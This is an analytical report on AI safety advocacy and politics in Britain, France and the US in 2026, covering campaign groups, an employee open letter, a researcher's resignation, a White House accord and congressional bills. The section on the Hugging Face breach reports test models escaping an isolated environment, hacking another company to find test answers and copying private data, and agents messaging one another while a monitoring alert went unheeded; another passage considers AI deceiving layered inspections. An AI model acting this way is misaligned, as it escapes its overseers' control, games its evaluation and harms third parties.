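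Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to back this bill but was "exploring" narrower measures. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. Stan (2026) notes in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that ControlAI published the letter.

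Burnham did adopt the international part. By 22 September he had said that he would use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
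- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

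He has not adopted the ban. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law and a shortage of energy and data centres already prevented anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. A lawyer interviewed for the article thought he had overstated the law. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, also rejected a dedicated AI law.

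### CeSIA in Paris

CeSIA's co-founder estimated in 2026 that the public doesn't see 70% of the group's work. That part consists of private memos and letters, each written for one policymaker. The group's public work includes a call for international "red lines", or limits that AI developers must never cross.

The co-founder used to bring prepared talking points to meetings and deliver them regardless of what the official was working on, an approach the co-founder now calls the "bazooka". CeSIA increasingly starts by finding out what the official needs that month. It might then write a short note or introduce an expert, even if the subject is not its main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question about AI risk and will have a reason to trust CeSIA's answer.

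One reported result is a change to the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which AI companies publish answers to questions about how they manage risk. CeSIA's co-founder says the group helped add questions on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which a model's risks become unreasonable. The process is voluntary, but the questions make it easier to notice when a company doesn't answer.

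CeSIA chose this route mainly because of who makes the decisions. A British prime minister comes from Parliament and needs its support, so enough worried MPs can force the government to act, and some of them may later become ministers. French voters elect a president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who is often not a member of parliament. Most AI law that applies in France also comes from the European Union. The European Parliament was decisive in passing the EU's AI Act, but the law's effect now depends largely on the European Commission officials who enforce it. International bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, consist mainly of governments.

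The number of decision-makers also affects how campaigners should behave. If an MP dislikes ControlAI's message, the group can try hundreds of others. CeSIA thinks only three or four people in the French executive may matter for a decision on AI, and they all know one another, so one bad meeting can do lasting damage. Those few people can also lose their posts at the next election, and CeSIA would then lose its access. Contacts across a broad group of MPs are less vulnerable to a change of government.

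### What each side says the other misses

CeSIA measures its success by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI doubts this measure. He argues that officials tend to cite what they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that CeSIA has adapted to the officials instead of changing their minds.

Private advice also lacks a way to correct mistakes. When a public campaign gets something wrong, opponents point it out. AIDS activists had to defend their ideas before researchers who knew the subject well. But a private memo may have only one reader, a busy official. Another person who works on AI policy in France warned that poor advice could make officials wary of everyone in the field, without anyone outside the room knowing why. Advisers who want to remain welcome also have a reason to avoid awkward subjects. CeSIA's co-founder accepts that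 an adviser must at some point describe the risks frankly or become a sycophant.

CeSIA's co-founder thinks outsiders who demand a moratorium sometimes neglect modest measures that could pass, such as transparency and incident reporting. Burnham's guardrails support this point, since they include both measures but not a ban. However, ControlAI's demand for a ban may have made the guardrails look moderate, as the radical flank effect would predict.

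Part of the dispute is about how safe a combination of modest measures would be. If a dangerous AI system had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of getting past each of three safeguards, and the safeguards failed independently, it would have a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. But a system clever enough to deceive one set of inspectors may deceive the others in the same way, and then the chance could be close to 10%. Insiders tend to think that more layers will remove much of the risk, while outsiders tend to expect the layers to fail together, which gives them little reason to spend years adding another.

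In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends combining several approaches. Some people would work to raise political interest, while others would develop measures that also serve a government's existing goals, such as preparing for a crisis. A third group would draft rules that are not yet politically possible, so they are ready when an incident draws attention to AI. The plan relies on these efforts complementing each other over time, because the drafts are useless until interest rises.

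CeSIA's co-founder concedes that outside pressure may have created the conditions that insiders used. English-language press coverage of AI risk made many officials easier to approach, though somebody still had to talk to them. CeSIA also commissioned a poll in which French supporters of AI red lines outnumbered opponents nine to one, and it cites the result to assure political advisers that a measure carries little risk. If CeSIA had three times the staff, its co-founder would assign a third of them to brief members of parliament, as ControlAI does.

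### Tracing an idea to its source

Burnham's speech on 30 November has several possible sources, so campaigners and officials could both claim credit for it. Sobel had asked for AI to be part of the G20 presidency, and the same request was in the September letter. Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks before the speech, told Burnham that the guardrails echoed the report. Burnham himself credited the UK AI Security Institute, which had just written to him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also credited conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic, and said some of the companies had told him that "intervention is needed". Byrne (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

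ControlAI is not on Burnham's list, but this is weak evidence against its influence. A prime minister has good reason to credit government scientists before a campaign group, and may not know which MPs or advisers first heard an idea from ControlAI. Other events had also put pressure on the government, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and reports of AI agents attacking government websites.

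Testimony is more convincing when it is specific and the witness gains little from it, as when Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. Dated drafts can be even more convincing. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit "the development, deployment, and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Sobel's bill uses the same phrase without the second comma.

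How much a match proves depends on how unusual the wording is. Suppose that someone initially sees a 20% chance that a memo shaped an official document, and then finds a phrase from the memo in it. If the memo did shape the document, the phrase had a 60% chance of appearing. If the phrase is so unusual that it would otherwise have had only a 3% chance, the probability that the memo shaped the document rises to

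(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 83%.

If the phrase is common in official documents and would have had a 50% chance of appearing anyway, the probability rises only to 23%. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real for CeSIA, which often reassures officials that a proposal is safe by pointing out that another official document already uses the same wording. This makes the proposal easier to adopt but CeSIA's contribution harder to detect.

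| Event | Evidence of the group's contribution | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax's speech, January 2026 | He thanked ControlAI for its help | Whether he would have raised the subject anyway, since the head of MI5 had recently warned about AI |
| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | ControlAI published a draft with matching language | Whether the bill influenced the government, which rejected it |
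| Burnham's G20 plan, September 2026 | Sobel and the signatories of the September letter had asked for it | Whether Burnham already intended it |
| Burnham's guardrails, November 2026 | He credited other sources | Whether ControlAI's briefings had made MPs or officials more receptive |
| New questions in the Hiroshima process | CeSIA's co-founder says the group helped add them | Who else proposed them, and what the earlier drafts contained |

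ControlAI has published its draft bill, its campaign statement and the names of many supporters, so others can trace much of what it contributed. But the British government has rejected the ban, the proposal that is easiest to trace to the group. CeSIA's co-founder lists four results that outsiders can check now or soon: the changes to the Hiroshima questions, a section of a UNESCO draft on red lines, a video with the French online journalist Hugo Décrypte, and the poll. Only the first two are changes to official documents, and an outsider would need CeSIA's dated memos or an official's account to confirm CeSIA's part in them.

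Even a perfectly traced memo would not establish complementarity, because it would show who wrote the words but not why the official accepted them. The official would also need to confirm that they first refused and then agreed because of public pressure, since an incident or a new minister could also explain the change. Neither group has published such a case. CeSIA could publish one without exposing its contacts by giving dated memos to a researcher who promised to keep the officials' names secret.

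### Decisions made in Washington

Even complete success in London or Paris would leave most frontier AI companies under another government's control. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

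Britain has some power over foreign companies that want to sell there. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect and test AI developers anywhere in the world if essential British services depended on their models. Smith, who opposes the clause, cites research that companies had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

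Reynolds said he opposed a law to slow AI because a company could respond to stricter rules by keeping its best models out of the country (International Business Times UK, *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law*, 2026). Researchers had warned MPs in July that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*, 2026). That weakens Reynolds's argument a little, because Britain might give up regulation and still lose access.

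CeSIA faces the same limit. Its co-founder says that American opposition has been the main obstacle in several international forums, and that if it lasts through 2028, CeSIA will have to postpone much of its strategy. The co-founder's main proposal is for people who can get access to the White House to do more inside work there.

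## The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies raised their concerns directly with the US government in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two outside nonprofits helped organise it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed most of the signatories, endorsed it within hours, so it is hard to tell whose views it expressed.

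### A request for brakes

The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore made one request, that the US government support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

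They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the letter's website that the tools should come first because a system for pacing AI is difficult to design and could do more harm than good if people had to invent it during a crisis.

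The letter does not describe the tools. Some experts suggest something like nuclear arms control, where each side can check that the others are keeping to a limit. Verification would make a company more confident that its rivals would slow down too, but it would not remove the direct cost of delay. Even with perfect verification, a company would need a reason to slow down, such as a law or its own fear of what it was building.

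### Two nonprofits and a former employee

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards as the nonprofits that helped organise the letter. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler is a former OpenAI safety researcher. When his departure became public in January 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quoted him describing the race to build AGI as a "very risky gamble".

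The nonprofits and the employees plausibly needed each other. Someone at Anthropic who asked OpenAI's staff to sign a letter might look like a competitor making trouble, while a nonprofit can approach both companies and hold the names of anonymous signatories. But a letter from the nonprofits alone would have attracted much less attention. The employees' own "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 had only 13 signatories. However, that letter criticised the companies, which could explain why fewer people signed it, even if the nonprofits' organising made no difference.

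It is unclear who wrote the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he said OpenAI researchers had done so. If the researchers acted on their own initiative, the letter began at least partly as a staff campaign. If management asked them to help, it was closer to corporate lobbying.

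### Who signed

The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). About 86% of the August signatories had signed by the first day, mostly before the public could read the letter.

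Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* includes an estimate of participation that machine learning researcher Andrew Trask made that evening.

| | Signatories | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share | Company's position that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No reported endorsement |

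These percentages are rough because LinkedIn totals depend on people's profiles, which some do not update after leaving a job. The Google figure is the least reliable. Its signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as the cloud business, but the LinkedIn total of 10,219 is far too low for the whole company. Google's parent, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people in 2025, according to Axios. Using that number, the share would be about 0.1%.

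Mowshowitz notes that the most prominent researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, which the averages also obscure. This matters for the letter's authority because a government deciding whether automated research is close would learn more from a chief scientist than from a recruiter.

### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face a week before the letter appeared. It had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test, and copied some of its private data. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never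 intended to release.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, before anyone had publicly identified the models. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

By 23 July the breach had prompted "fresh calls for curbs on the technology", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its training because of it.

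But the breach explains only part of the letter. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The letter does not mention the breach, and its main concern is automated research, not security during tests. The letter's website published 70 comments from signatories on the first day, and only one, by a data engineer at Meta, mentioned Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff may have avoided the subject while the company was investigating, but people at Anthropic and Google had less reason to.

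The most worrying details also came too late to influence the first signatories. On 26 August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI's AI agents had been leaving one another messages through an internal system since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed some of this in late May and that a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but on-call staff let the test continue. By 26 August, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

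The breach probably helped the letter's reception more than it shaped its content. It gave journalists and officials a concrete example of AI escaping control, and it gave OpenAI a strong reason to appear cautious that week.

### How mild should the wording be?

Mowshowitz thinks the letter said about as much as it could without losing important signatures. It distinguished preparing to intervene from actually intervening, used the word "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and did not spell out that AI might kill everyone. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act.

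Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, criticized the letter clause by clause as too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers disagreeing about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing. He argued that the authorities would close the bridge at once, and that nobody would begin a joint statement with its benefits for commuters.

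Soares also thought that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, when some signatories meant human extinction. The letter proposes using extra time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which he expected to be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter that said "stop". Soares still called the letter progress and was glad it existed.

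The signatories' comments support Mowshowitz's prediction. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Several of these people would probably have refused to sign Soares's version.

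The letter's breadth also helped people at rival companies learn where others stood. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. It helps a researcher who privately wants to slow down to know that a rival's chief scientist wants the option too. A stronger letter with fewer senior signatories would have done less to create that common knowledge.

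But the mild wording meant that a government could satisfy the request by funding some research on verification, without ever limiting a company. The letter also left its supporters without an agreed trigger for a slowdown, so they would have to settle on one later, possibly during a crisis.

### "They could just stop"

Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The letter argues that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. OpenAI's response to the breach weakens that argument a little. It paused part of the training of its next models without waiting for other companies, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. But OpenAI was repairing its own security after an embarrassing failure, which is a stronger reason to pause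 than a general worry about the race. When Altman met officials in Washington the week of the letter, he mainly discussed the capabilities of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra models.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories acknowledged this problem by asking for an international effort, but their request does not solve it. The Trump administration had argued that international rules would hold the United States back.

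Some critics also feared that limits on AI would protect the largest companies from competition. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", technology companies had published a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It eventually had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia and OpenAI, which signed later. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and gives a few providers control of vital technology. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case on the day the pacing letter came out, and complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

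The pacing letter gives established companies no advantage, because it proposes no licence, threshold or ban, but they could gain one if they design the tools for pacing. The day before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and training methods behind China's open-weight models, although he did not support banning such models. Such rules could well hurt Anthropic's competitors. Some signatories shared the concern, including Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. He signed partly in the hope of a better design.

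### Staff pressure or company policy?

An employee's signature on a letter is weaker evidence of concern when the employer endorses the letter than when the employer opposes it. As an invented example, suppose that one employee in five is seriously worried about the race. If signing might damage a career, perhaps 10% of the worried employees and 1% of the others would sign, so 71% of the signatures would come from worried employees. If the employer approves, perhaps 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others would sign. There would be about four times as many signatures, but only 33% of them would come from worried employees.

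People seem to have found this letter fairly safe to sign. A copy of the list made on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so 24% of the signatories withheld their names. About half of those who signed the February letter against the Pentagon's terms had withheld theirs. All four people who signed "Right to Warn" in 2024 while working at OpenAI did so anonymously, whereas more than four-fifths of the OpenAI employees who signed this letter gave their names.

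About a third of Google's signatories withheld their names, compared with roughly a quarter at Anthropic and under a fifth at OpenAI. Approval from company leaders explains only some of this variation. Google had not endorsed the letter, so its staff may have felt less safe giving their names. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and its signatories were still more likely than OpenAI's to stay anonymous. Some may have worried more about strangers online than about their managers.

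The letter largely repeated Anthropic's own policy. The company said its research, published the month before, pointed to the need for such tools. The signatures from Meta are better evidence of independent opinion, because its chief scientist and about 60 colleagues signed while their chief executive was arguing for wider access to powerful AI. Swante Scholz, an employee at Google, wrote publicly that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Criticising one's employer by name is riskier than signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed.

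The signatories did not, as a group, threaten to resign if their company failed to act. Many people signed, but there was almost no chance that any one of them would leave over the issue, so their employers had little to fear. One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and doubted that this one would influence the US government. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that such letters are "damn useful" because they give officials political cover to act.

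Outsiders could still quote the endorsements later to put pressure on the companies. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI did something similar in a letter calling on the companies to agree immediately among themselves on a framework for pacing AI, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

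## Public alarm and political response, September to December 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 seems to have alarmed Congress more than the July letter, which had more than a thousand signatures. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. By the end of the month, several chief executives had asked for limits on their own industry, members of both parties had proposed rules, and President Trump had signed an agreement with the leading companies. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

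### A resignation and a reply

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity when he left, which made it harder to accuse him of profiting from the alarm.

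Coxon thought the companies' safety research was inadequate given the pressure to build quickly, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

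Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). If that figure is X's view count, the number of people was probably smaller.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another current Anthropic employee, wrote that human extinction could come in the next few years.

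Earlier departures from OpenAI offer a rough comparison. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left, and Steven Adler called the race to AGI a gamble after leaving, but Congress did not respond to either with a rush of proposals. Unlike them, Coxon had the immediate public agreement of a senior colleague who had stayed. Sceptics can dismiss someone who quits as disgruntled, or someone who stays as a promoter of the company's products, but it is harder to dismiss both when they give the same warning.

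A new outsider and an employee insider seem to have made each other more effective here, but other things had also changed. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, which made losing control of AI sound less like science fiction. Many people had probably seen Coxon's posts before Hubinger replied, so the reply may have added more to the warning's credibility than to its reach.

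### Congress with four days left

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI with members from both parties. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader one. Many Democrats already talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

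Some lawmakers also found the warning too extreme. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such predictions usually damage their own credibility. But expertise was scarce in Congress as well, and the lawmaker supported a special committee because its staff could learn about AI so that other committees' staff would not have to.

The most promising talks were in the Senate, between Republican Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, the senators disagreed again about how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

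Senate negotiators, apparently in the same talks, were considering a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could have asked AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

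This proposal was stronger on safety than California's SB 53, which contains no general duty of care. But it offered to replace state laws with federal rules, much the same trade that unions and most safety groups had rejected in June. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

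### Amodei's essay and Trump's answer

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In earlier years he had argued that a careful company could make its competitors more careful by succeeding. He now wrote that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. One reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since about the start of the summer. The essay included a three-part plan for regulation.

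The resignation may well have affected when the September essay appeared and how many people read it, but Coxon's post cannot have been the only reason for the essay. Anthropic had already called in June for a coordinated way to pause AI. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

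Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The heads of four rival developers had now publicly accepted that the industry should slow down, which went further than company leaders' usual competition to sound responsible.

In a social media post on 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that he described efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Johnson largely deferred to the White House and said Congress should "not smother American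 innovation".

### The White House accord and the blocked bill

Fifteen days later Trump invited the executives to the White House. The meeting produced a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it along with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. No campaign group, outside evaluator or employee representative signed it.

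The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Companies promised robust internal controls and an independent external auditor to check that they worked. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

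*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another. According to the document, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

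The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require safety testing before companies release new models. He asked for unanimous consent, which can pass a bill in minutes but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had first planned to make the request on 24 September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

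The accord is the clearest sign that the alarm affected Trump. On 14 September he treated the danger as invented, but by the end of the month he was holding a meeting to address Americans' fears about AI. Executives had the access to negotiate a response, and public worry gave Trump a reason to want one. Perhaps neither would have produced the accord alone. If so, insiders and outsiders complemented each other. But the companies can abandon the promise they made, as Google abandoned its pledge on AI weapons.

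The accord may also have made legislation less likely. A politician who wanted to look responsive could now point to an agreement that all the main companies had signed. The government and the companies could reduce the pressure on them without doing much, since most of the promised steps required no new law and some required no new conduct. But Cruz might have objected to Warner's bill even without the accord, and the Senate talks had already stalled that morning.

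Trump later wavered on regulation. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director Jay Clayton. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any robust form of regulation.

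### Seven federal proposals

Members of Congress had at least seven different proposals for AI safety by the end of September.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Safety tests before a model's release | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Duty of care draft | Senate negotiators, apparently including Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Reasonable precautions; power to block models; no separate state laws | Talks stalled by 29 September |
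| Federal evaluation programme | Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Government assessment and monitoring of AI systems | Sponsors asked party leaders for a vote |
| Senate "kill switch" bill | John Kennedy (R) | A shutdown mechanism that companies control | Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September |
| House "kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | A shutdown mechanism that a person can activate | Introduced before the September alarm |
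| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) | Comprehensive national rules | Trahan proposed keeping stronger state laws on 19 November |
| Pause and ban | Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Sponsors announced it in September |

Four of the seven proposals had sponsors from both parties, which is unusual in a divided Congress, but the sponsors disagreed about what to regulate. One idea was a kill switch, which helps only after someone notices a system misbehaving. Another was testing, which is supposed to find problems before release, but the models that broke into other companies' computers in the summer did so during tests. A third was a pause, which would affect the training of models that nobody had yet built.

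Kennedy defended his own bill partly because it was modest. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought a general AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the weeks after it.

### The second round of appeals

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the companies asked for rules again. Amodei published a sequel that was much more specific about legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the danger depends on the choices of AI developers and the societies that govern them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, divides the legislative proposals into five principles:

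- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators must work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
- The industry must pace its progress at the frontier.

The speed limit is the most novel of these. Amodei suggests a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 180 days to build its first model and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The next models would take 90 days, 45 days and so on, and the total would never exceed 360 days, however many models the company built. With a 90-day wait after each model, the company could build only about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked.

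The wait would give evaluators a predictable period to examine each model. It would not limit how much more capable each model could be than the last, so a company might respond by making fewer, larger jumps in capability. That is presumably one reason Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block a training run or a release.

Altman and Brockman instead proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed Andy Burnham's call for a global agreement that keeps humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". All four companies wanted rules, but they had not agreed on a bill.

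### Two theories of attention

Political scientists have two well-known explanations of what happens to an issue after a burst of public alarm. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, using environmental pollution as his main example. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become eager to solve it quickly. Next they learn what a solution would require, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from the present situation. Interest gradually falls as people get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. The problem then gets less attention than at its peak but more than before the alarm, partly because new laws and agencies survive.

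John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the US government in the 1970s and 1980s, distinguished three things that usually develop separately: a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal, and political conditions that favour action. A crisis or an election can bring them together and open what he called a policy window. The window closes quickly, so advocates need to prepare a proposal beforehand.

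Downs's and Kingdon's accounts could both be right about the same episode, but they imply different priorities for campaigners. Downs's cycle suggests that they should win durable institutions before interest fades, while Kingdon's account favours drafting bills and finding sponsors in quiet years.

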